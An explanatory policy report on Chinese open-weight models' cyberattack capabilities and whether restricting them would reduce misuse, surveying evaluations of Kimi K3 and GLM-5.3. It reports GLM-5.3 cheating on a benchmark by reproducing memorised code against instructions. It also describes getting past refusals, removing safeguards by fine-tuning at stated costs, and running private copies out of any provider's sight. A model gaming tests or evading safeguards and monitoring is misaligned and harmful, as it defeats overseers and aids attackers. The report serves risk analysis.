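# Would restricting Chinese open-weight AI models reduce misuse, and what can preparation do instead?

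## Open-weight models and the dispute over Chinese releases

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Chinese companies now publish the most capable open-weight models, which trail the best American models by some months. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models.

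A model that is good at repairing software is also good at finding flaws in it and writing code that exploits them. American officials and legislators have therefore asked whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Their critics ask what a restriction could achieve against people who mean harm when copies of the models' files are already on computers around the world.

### Weights and what follows from publishing them

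A language model converts text into numbers, runs them through a very long calculation, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation, and training sets them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the 2026 dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on one consumer hard disk.

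Users of a closed model send requests to a service and have no access to the weights. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer can tighten a filter, watch for suspicious use, cut off access or shut the system down. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this to the copies. Access varies within both categories. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them, or train them further on examples the customer chooses, and a few open releases include the training data and code. Most open releases don't, which is why specialists tend to avoid the popular label "open source".

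Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, named five properties that set open weights apart:

1. Access is broad. A licence can exclude some users, but the developer has little means of enforcing it, so the barriers that remain are skill and computing power.
2. Users can customise the model. The fine-tuning that adapts it to legal drafting or a minority language can also remove its safeguards, such as the refusals it learned in training.
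3. Users can run it on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to anyone.
4. The developer cannot recall it. A hosting site can delete its own copy, but people who have already downloaded the file keep it and can pass it on.
5. The developer cannot monitor or moderate its use.

The features of open-weight models that matter most for misuse are that users can customise them and developers cannot recall them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The Chinese developer Zhipu co-wrote that framework, so the point is common ground between the two countries. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a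 few thousand dollars of computing.

Companies that host open-weight models may be able to see use that the developer cannot. A model of K3's size will not run on an ordinary computer, so many of its users will rent it from a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues noted that companies specialising in hosting models know which ones their customers run. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, who can afford the chips and engineers. But they add that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version, so that nobody else has to repeat the work.

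### Who publishes them

Four Chinese developers come up repeatedly in the dispute. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 model. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen family. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, makes Kimi. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly in *Beyond DeepSeek*, so a measure against any one company leaves many alternatives.

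American developers also publish weights, and many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open weights since 2019, and Google, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI also have open models. But American releases have lost ground. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues found 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ahead of gpt-oss-120b, the highest-ranked American open model, on a leaderboard based on users' votes (they warn that developers can game such rankings). Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, a public library of models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that the library held more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone by March 2026.

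### Misuse and the other complaints

Misuse is deliberate harm that a person or group does with a model's help. A gang that uses Kimi to break into a hospital's network would be an example, wherever the gang and the hospital are. The American case against Chinese models includes at least five other complaints, and a measure that addresses one complaint may do nothing about the others.

The concern about data exposure is that what users type ends up in China. CyberScoop reported that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel" for foreign intelligence gathering. That charge is about DeepSeek's hosted service, whereas a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers does not have to send the developer anything.

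Hidden behaviour is part of a model's weights, so it remains when customers run the model on their own servers. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee found that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) lists censorship among the legislators' concerns, and this can also be built into a model's answers. In both cases the people at risk are those who adopt the model, and they can protect themselves by choosing another.

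The committees press hardest on commercial dependence. Their precedent is Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats dependence and proliferation as a single channel of risk. For misuse the two are separate, because criminals can still use a model that no American business relies on.

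Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In April 2026 the White House alleged that China was running industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American developers, according to MeriTalk. Curbs on distillation could indirectly affect misuse by delaying attackers' access to the next Chinese model, but they would not affect weights that are already public.

The House investigation centred on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that they used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. If all three switched to American models, they would be less exposed to hidden behaviour and to a supplier's change of terms, but the switch would not affect the gang attacking the hospital.

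### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues also supplied the usual measure of misuse, marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. For example, a thief can already use free scanning tools to find which well-known flaws a company's servers have, so a new open model that does this equally well adds almost no risk. But if the model can turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack overnight, and only a few expert teams could do so before its release, the extra attacks that follow are the marginal risk.

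In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for it and there was no evidence that they had used open models successfully. They used the same method and judged the marginal risk high for fake sexual images of real people. Open models have since become far better at finding software flaws, so their verdict on that risk is out of date, but the method still holds.

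How much an open model adds to the risk of misuse depends on what is already available. An open model that can write working exploits adds a great deal if only well-guarded closed models could do so before, but little if K3, with equal ability, is already on thousands of disks. Similarly, a restriction that takes away one model removes only the abilities that its substitutes lack.

Bengio and colleagues warn that judging releases one at a time can miss how small increases in risk add up. In a hypothetical example, if each of ten successive releases raised the number of successful attacks by 2%, every increase might look tolerable, but together they would raise the number by about 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). The decision to allow each release could be defensible even if nobody would have chosen the combined increase.

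### From Kimi K3 to the House report

The dispute began before K3 appeared. On 29 April 2026, a week after the White House made its distillation accusation, the two House committees opened their investigation. Their chairmen named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

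Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. In blind comparisons, developers preferred it to every leading American model for one kind of coding, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot promised the weights for 27 July. For those eleven days K3 was in effect a closed model, which people could use through Moonshot's service but could not inspect or run themselves. This was also the last period in which anyone could have stopped its release. The Beijing Municipal Government publicised the model on 18 July in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

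Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot AI posted K3's weights on Hugging Face on the promised day, under a licence that lets users modify the model and run it locally. Hosting companies outside China, including Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, had K3 running on their systems the same day, according to the Chinese business reporter 李 (2026) in *Kimi K3全栈开源，创下平台成立以来最快发布增长纪录*.

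American officials accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5, a closed model made by the American company Anthropic. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the dates made distillation unlikely. Officials still floated restrictions, including using emergency economic powers and banning Chinese models from government systems. A group of 179 AI companies, which OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined, urged officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted action against distillation and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

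On 31 July Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar said they were continuing their joint inquiry (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). In early September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

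The committees reported on 20 November. The full title of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) ends "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models", which fairly reflects its emphasis. Four of the five findings deal with adoption, price, distillation and dependence. Only the fifth deals with the growing danger of the models themselves, although the chairmen stress in their foreword that Chinese developers are making powerful cyber capabilities freely available.

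### Stopping a release and restricting use

China's authorities and developers can stop a release if they act before publication. Zhipu has shown that a developer can at least delay one. Tse and colleagues describe how Zhipu, citing the risk of harmful use, first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through a hosted service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The Chinese government has also reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models.

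Only Beijing can stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing a model's weights. Washington can restrict which models its residents use and which ones companies on its territory host, and it can restrict trade with the developers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that export controls on chips may slow the training of later models but cannot prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Beijing's power ends at publication, because Chinese rules give it no way to recall copies held abroad.

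*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens weights to encryption software rather than centrifuges, because they are files that spread instantly, and concludes that closing access alone moves the problem to places that are harder to see. The comparison is a little too neat, because encryption runs on any phone, whereas a model like K3 needs a roomful of expensive chips or a company willing to rent them out. A restriction on use and hosting mainly binds people who obey the law and largely fails to reach attackers abroad. How much it reduces misuse therefore depends on how much attackers rely on suppliers that the restricting government can reach.

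Six steps lead from a laboratory to a victim, and different people can intervene at each:

1. Training. The developer produces the weights with the help of chips and, in some cases, the outputs of stronger models. Foreign governments can try to withhold both.
2. Publication. The developer decides, and China's authorities can overrule it.
3. Copying. Hosting sites can delete their own copies, but not the ones that people have already downloaded.
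4. Running. The attacker needs hardware, and whoever rents it out may be able to see what it is doing.
5. The harmful act. The attacker turns the model on a target, which is a crime in most places whatever tool the attacker used.
6. Defence. The attack fails if the target's owners have already fixed the flaw, and they can do that without anyone's agreement in Beijing.

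## How capable the leading Chinese open models are at cyberattack

A published model helps an attacker only with the parts of an attack that it can do. The attacker has to find a flaw in a piece of software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the system do what the attacker wants. The attacker then has to work slowly from the first machine to the ones that hold something worth stealing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns against treating finding flaws and writing exploits as one skill. In early 2026 Anthropic described its Opus 4.6 model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In the company's internal tests, the model almost never built a working exploit unaided.

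Testers usually describe how open-weight models compare with closed ones as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Two government bodies do much of the public testing, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

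A year ago the Chinese models were well behind American ones. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Two older models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, solved 73.5% and 46.9%.

### The British study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed measurement of the lag. AISI tested two open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on short tasks and a long simulated attack, and identified the closed models with the most similar results.

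The test had 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as breaking weak cryptography, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen are within reach of a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 call for three to ten years, and eight call for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

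The long test used a cyber range, a simulated network for testing whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The results don't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing during a long task.

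AISI estimated overall that open models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the range's long attack. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on the long attack must have been more than seven months. AISI gives the range less weight than the short tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

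The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A run that stalls early is worth less than one that goes further, so AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Per task, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

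AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so its bills may have differed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that DeepSeek has since raised its output prices, on 16 August, by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6. Even if the whole bill rose by a factor of 4.6, V4-Pro would still solve one of those tasks for about $1.30, so an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

### Kimi K3

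UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their usual tests, so *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on one exploit benchmark and one cyber range.

The benchmark was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed it, and it has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches:

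1. It gets the program to run the faulty code and makes it crash.
2. It reads and writes the program's memory at will.
3. It takes control of what the program does next.
4. It runs code of its own choosing, which gives an attacker control of the target.

K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3's score came entirely from partial credit. It did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models reached it on 20 on average. A partial exploit is of little use to a criminal who wants to take over a victim's browser. But with only 41 attempts, K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. V8 is also a hard target because Google spends heavily on defending it, and many organisations run software that is much easier to break.

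On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, so the other nine averaged about step 15. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in.

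The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own servers and also found that it could sometimes finish a long attack. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model, open or closed, had scored zero on it. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, so open models reached that point roughly half a year later. K3 failed on Irregular's hardest suite, which requires finding new flaws in real software. It made progress but did not demonstrate a working attack. Irregular thinks K3 knows nearly enough about security but struggles to keep a long operation on course.

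### GLM-5.3 and working exploits

K3 was the strongest open model at hacking for less than a month. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, announcing it on 14 August and saying that the weights would follow two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the House committees' November report, the Homeland Security Committee wrote that an American developer had found Zhipu's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. The model was GLM-5.3, and the developer was Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview and in April had thought it too dangerous for general release.

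GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain to post-training, the training done after a model has learned from its main body of text. It adds that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in two months. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 within six hours each, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 70 for K3.

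Closed models had also improved. In their Reuters report on the launch, Baptista and Chen compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which completed 247 of the same tasks. Zhipu's table, however, lists that score under Fable 5, another Anthropic model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 293.

ExploitBench makes it possible to put most of these models on one scale, although different testers ran them:

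| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 54.4% | Zhipu |
| Mythos Preview | closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 76.5% | Zhipu |
| Mythos 5 | closed | 78.0% | Zhipu |

GLM-5.3 scores just below Mythos Preview, but the real difference is probably somewhat larger. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which used CAISI's own version of the benchmark, scored the older Zhipu model three points lower than Zhipu did. If GLM-5.3 lost a similar amount, it would score about 51%. The committees' word "comparable" is therefore a little generous, and "nears" is more accurate, the verb used in the title of trade journalist Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview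 in Exploit Tests* (2026).

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has called for safety tests of capable models, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

But testers with less at stake agree that capability is rising. On 17 September CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable of developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

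Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on the 13 scenarios of CyScenarioBench, and the model completed three of them at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how, in those three, the model started from a single compromised application, reached internal services, built alternative routes through the network when it needed them and coordinated work on several machines. It also wrote its own tools for extracting data and repaired them when they broke. Irregular had not recorded a better result for an open-weight model.

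AISI had warned in July that its estimate of the lag between closed and open models could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to repeating it in exploit writing within four or five months. That is about the lag AISI had measured, but the jump in capability was much bigger this time. By the end of the summer, an open model could write a working exploit alone, which the best closed models could rarely do in February.

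### How the models responded to harmful requests

Refusals hardly slowed any of these tests. V4-Pro occasionally declined one of AISI's short tasks, usually one involving reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking again. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios.

CAISI sent 30 plainly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, and it never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. Security researchers routinely write exploits for known flaws, so an attacker who doesn't state a motive looks much like a defender. Training a model to refuse all such work would make it less useful to the people who fix software.

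Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests, and between 64% and 100% of the attempts succeeded. None worked against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. All these tests used only prompting. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals.

For the capability tests, CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as the filters that screen requests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The lag is therefore measured between a Chinese model that anyone can use and a version of an American model that most people cannot get. A criminal who cannot get past the safeguards on Mythos 5 cannot use the capability behind its 78% score, and GLM-5.3 may be the best model for writing exploits available to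 that person. Compared with what low-skilled attackers can otherwise use, an open release adds more risk than a lag of a few months suggests.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates of the lag based on general ability tend to be shorter than AISI's. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a broad index to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, was 64 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Mozilla puts the general lag at about 4.4 months and cites an Epoch AI estimate of four months.

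General ability is a poor guide to hacking ability. According to Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 and K3 are almost level on several coding tests, scoring 88.2 and 88.3 on one and 66.9 and 67.5 on another. Yet GLM-5.3 scores 54.4% on ExploitBench and K3 scores 32.2%. A single model can also lag by different amounts in general and cyber ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model released six months earlier, in December 2025, but similar in cyber ability to one released four months earlier, in February 2026. All the cyber tests described above came before K3.1 Pro, and its 64-day lag in general ability doesn't show how well it hacks. Moonshot might have improved its hacking ability as much as Zhipu improved GLM's, or hardly at all.

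Even among cyber tests, the choice of benchmark can change how far behind the Chinese models appear. CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real, has become too easy to separate the models in Zhipu's table. All eight scored between 77% and 85%, including GLM-5.2, which could barely exploit what it found. GLM-5.3's score of 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, therefore doesn't show that the Chinese model has caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, observe that every benchmark becomes too easy because its designers aim it at the models of their day. Anthropic had the same problem with exploits in April, when no public benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared soon afterwards.

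Scores for finding flaws may also be too high because models have memorised the code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model used code it had reconstructed from memory, according to Pogorelec. This code sometimes provided an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what the model had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to.

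Zhipu cut off most internet access during its CyberGym test to prevent cheating, but the model could still draw on code from its training data. Closed models can too, so memorization inflates estimates of absolute skill more than it distorts the comparison between open and closed models. This inflation matters most when an attacker's target runs private software, which was not in the training data.

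The lag is longer on long tasks than on short ones. In AISI's study, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the range. Two models that perform almost equally on single steps can differ widely on a 32-step attack. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes all 32 steps in about 19% of runs (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). At 98%, it completes them in about 52%.

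Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months comes from data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74), or twelve hours when the open ones manage about seven. The difference in ability can grow even if the lag stays the same. If the task length for closed models doubled every three months, for example, a 4.4-month lag would mean they could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

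Results also depend on the testers' set-up and on how much time and how many tokens they allow. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. K3 completed 36 of the ExploitGym tasks with a two-hour limit and 70 with a six-hour limit. The difference is partly because K3 runs slowly, which need not matter to a patient attacker. But when AISI repeated the short tasks with its full suite of 96 and twenty times as many tokens, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

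The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April without releasing it generally. For those defenders, the lag began in April. Companies outside the programme had to wait for a model they could buy, so they had less time before GLM-5.3 arrived.

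The lag also grows between open releases. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no open model had overtaken it in the meantime.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues find that it moves in cycles, in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out how it did so and catch up. They calculate that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. Raschka's figures don't show a steady decline. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber capability did fall between 2025 and mid-2026, but they compare only two periods, and the lag could grow again when a closed model next jumps ahead.

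### What a simulated network leaves out

A cyber range is easier to attack than a well-defended company. "The Last Ones" has no security staff watching for intruders and none of the software that companies use to detect and block them, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also made sure there is a path from the first step to the last. The attack starts inside the network, so the test doesn't measure how well a model breaks in from outside.

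The lack of alarms in the simulation matters most for a model like K3, which completed the range once in ten runs. If that is its true rate, an attacker in the simulation has a better than even chance of at least one success after seven runs, and each extra run takes only more computing. In a real company, any failed run might alert the security team, who could block the way in before the attacker tried again. A criminal who is willing to rob any company can avoid this by trying many companies once each, but that is much less useful to an attacker who needs to get into a particular hospital or ministry.

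The tests can also understate the danger, because they measure what a model does alone. GLM-5.2 tended to stall around step 11, but an experienced criminal could solve that step by hand and let the model continue. None of these tests measured how far the two would get together.

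## How published weights reach an attacker, and what attackers have used

A criminal who wants to use an open-weight model first has to get a copy and find hardware to run it on. The copy is free. How the criminal gets the hardware largely determines who else could notice.

### From the first download to a private machine

The original download usually comes from Hugging Face or from ModelScope, a similar library that Alibaba runs in China. The attacker needs enough disk space for the weights. K3 is 1.56 terabytes and takes about a day and a half to download on a 100-megabit connection. The library's staff can log the account or network address behind a download, but at this point they can't tell a criminal from a student or a bank.

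Other people then publish their own versions. Some compress the model to fit on fewer chips, some train it further for a language or profession, and some remove its refusals. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post on the tests that Anthropic published in September, reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that people can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that tracing these derivatives is far harder than finding a piece of network equipment. Attackers can find altered versions with a simple search. A library can delete uploads that advertise their missing safeguards, but it may overlook those with names that don't mention the change.

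An attacker without suitable hardware can pay a company to run the model for them. The attacker needs an account and a way to pay, and the company may be able to see their requests. The attacker can also rent chips and load a private copy of the model. The owner of the chips then knows who is paying, how many chips they use and where their network traffic goes, but usually not what they ask the model.

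When an attacker runs the model on their own machines, nobody else sees it being used. The first outsiders who might notice anything are the victim's security staff, who see an intruder's traffic and have to guess what produced it.

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four groups, all of which gain access as soon as it is released. Ordinary users run the model unmodified and rely on tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can retrain it on a single machine. Professional teams can modify both the model and the software around it. The best-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

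### The cost of removing safeguards

The House committee's estimate of a few thousand dollars probably comes from Anthropic. The committee gives it just after describing Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3, and it is consistent with Anthropic's figure. According to Vonk, Anthropic's researchers removed the refusals with about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth roughly $4,400. They thought a team that had done it before would need about 600 hours, or $1,200.

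GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before it was altered and between 2% and 12% afterward. The altered version answered science questions as well as the original.

These sums cover computing but not labor. Anthropic's researchers are specialists, and a beginner would probably waste a good deal of computing first. But someone who downloads a copy that someone else has already altered pays nothing. Removing safety training was cheap with earlier models too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200.

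The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies the highly motivated minority as the concern. For cyberattacks, even that minority may not need to remove them, since GLM-5.2 wrote exploits for CAISI with its safeguards in place.

A developer could in principle delete the dangerous skill itself, so that an attacker who removed the model's refusals would recover little. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests this idea on harmless stand-ins, such as recalling facts and running code. No method it tested met all three goals, which were to work on a finished model, survive tampering and leave neighbouring skills intact. Hacking would be especially hard to delete because it overlaps so much with repairing software.

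### Hardware, skill, tools and access

Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. If each cost $30,000, buying them would cost about $1.9 million. Anthropic's figures imply a rental price of about $2 per chip per hour, or about $3,100 a day for 64 chips, though the newest chips cost more to rent. A ransomware gang that expects a six-figure payment could still afford a week's rental, but a casual attacker with little money could not.

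A lone attacker can probably manage with fewer than 64 chips, because they don't need the memory and speed to serve thousands of customers, as a company does. K3's weights would fit on about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each (1,560 / 80 = 19.5), and a few more chips would provide enough memory to run the model slowly. Further compression would not help much. People usually shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, but K3's files already use only about 4.5 bits per weight, compared with the 16 bits common in training.

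Smaller models do more to weaken the hardware limit. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, the smallest of which could run on a laptop. Such models lose some of the original's ability, but the loss may not matter for a particular job. One of Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, a known flaw in Chrome. Vonk reports that the model turned the flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, and that the run would have cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices.

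That result bears on an argument Nathan Lambert made in April, when Mythos Preview had just appeared and people feared an open model of equal ability. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he pointed out that to gain such a capability, an attacker needs not only the weights but also enough computing power to run the model and a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keeps it on task.

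Lambert's list is still accurate, but the items on it have become cheap. Weights that come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits have been free since the end of August. Harnesses are free or inexpensive, and some were built for security testers. As for computing, security researchers were already worried in June that GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as its closed rivals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

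The $20.40 Flash run understates the cost of a successful attack a little, because most attempts fail. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or about one in eight. If every attempt cost $20.40, a success would cost about $170 on average, and some flaws could not be exploited however often the attacker tried. The $20.40 is also the price on Zhipu's own service, where the company can see the requests. If eight rented chips were enough to run a private copy, eight hours on them would cost $128, about six times as much per run, which almost any criminal could still afford.

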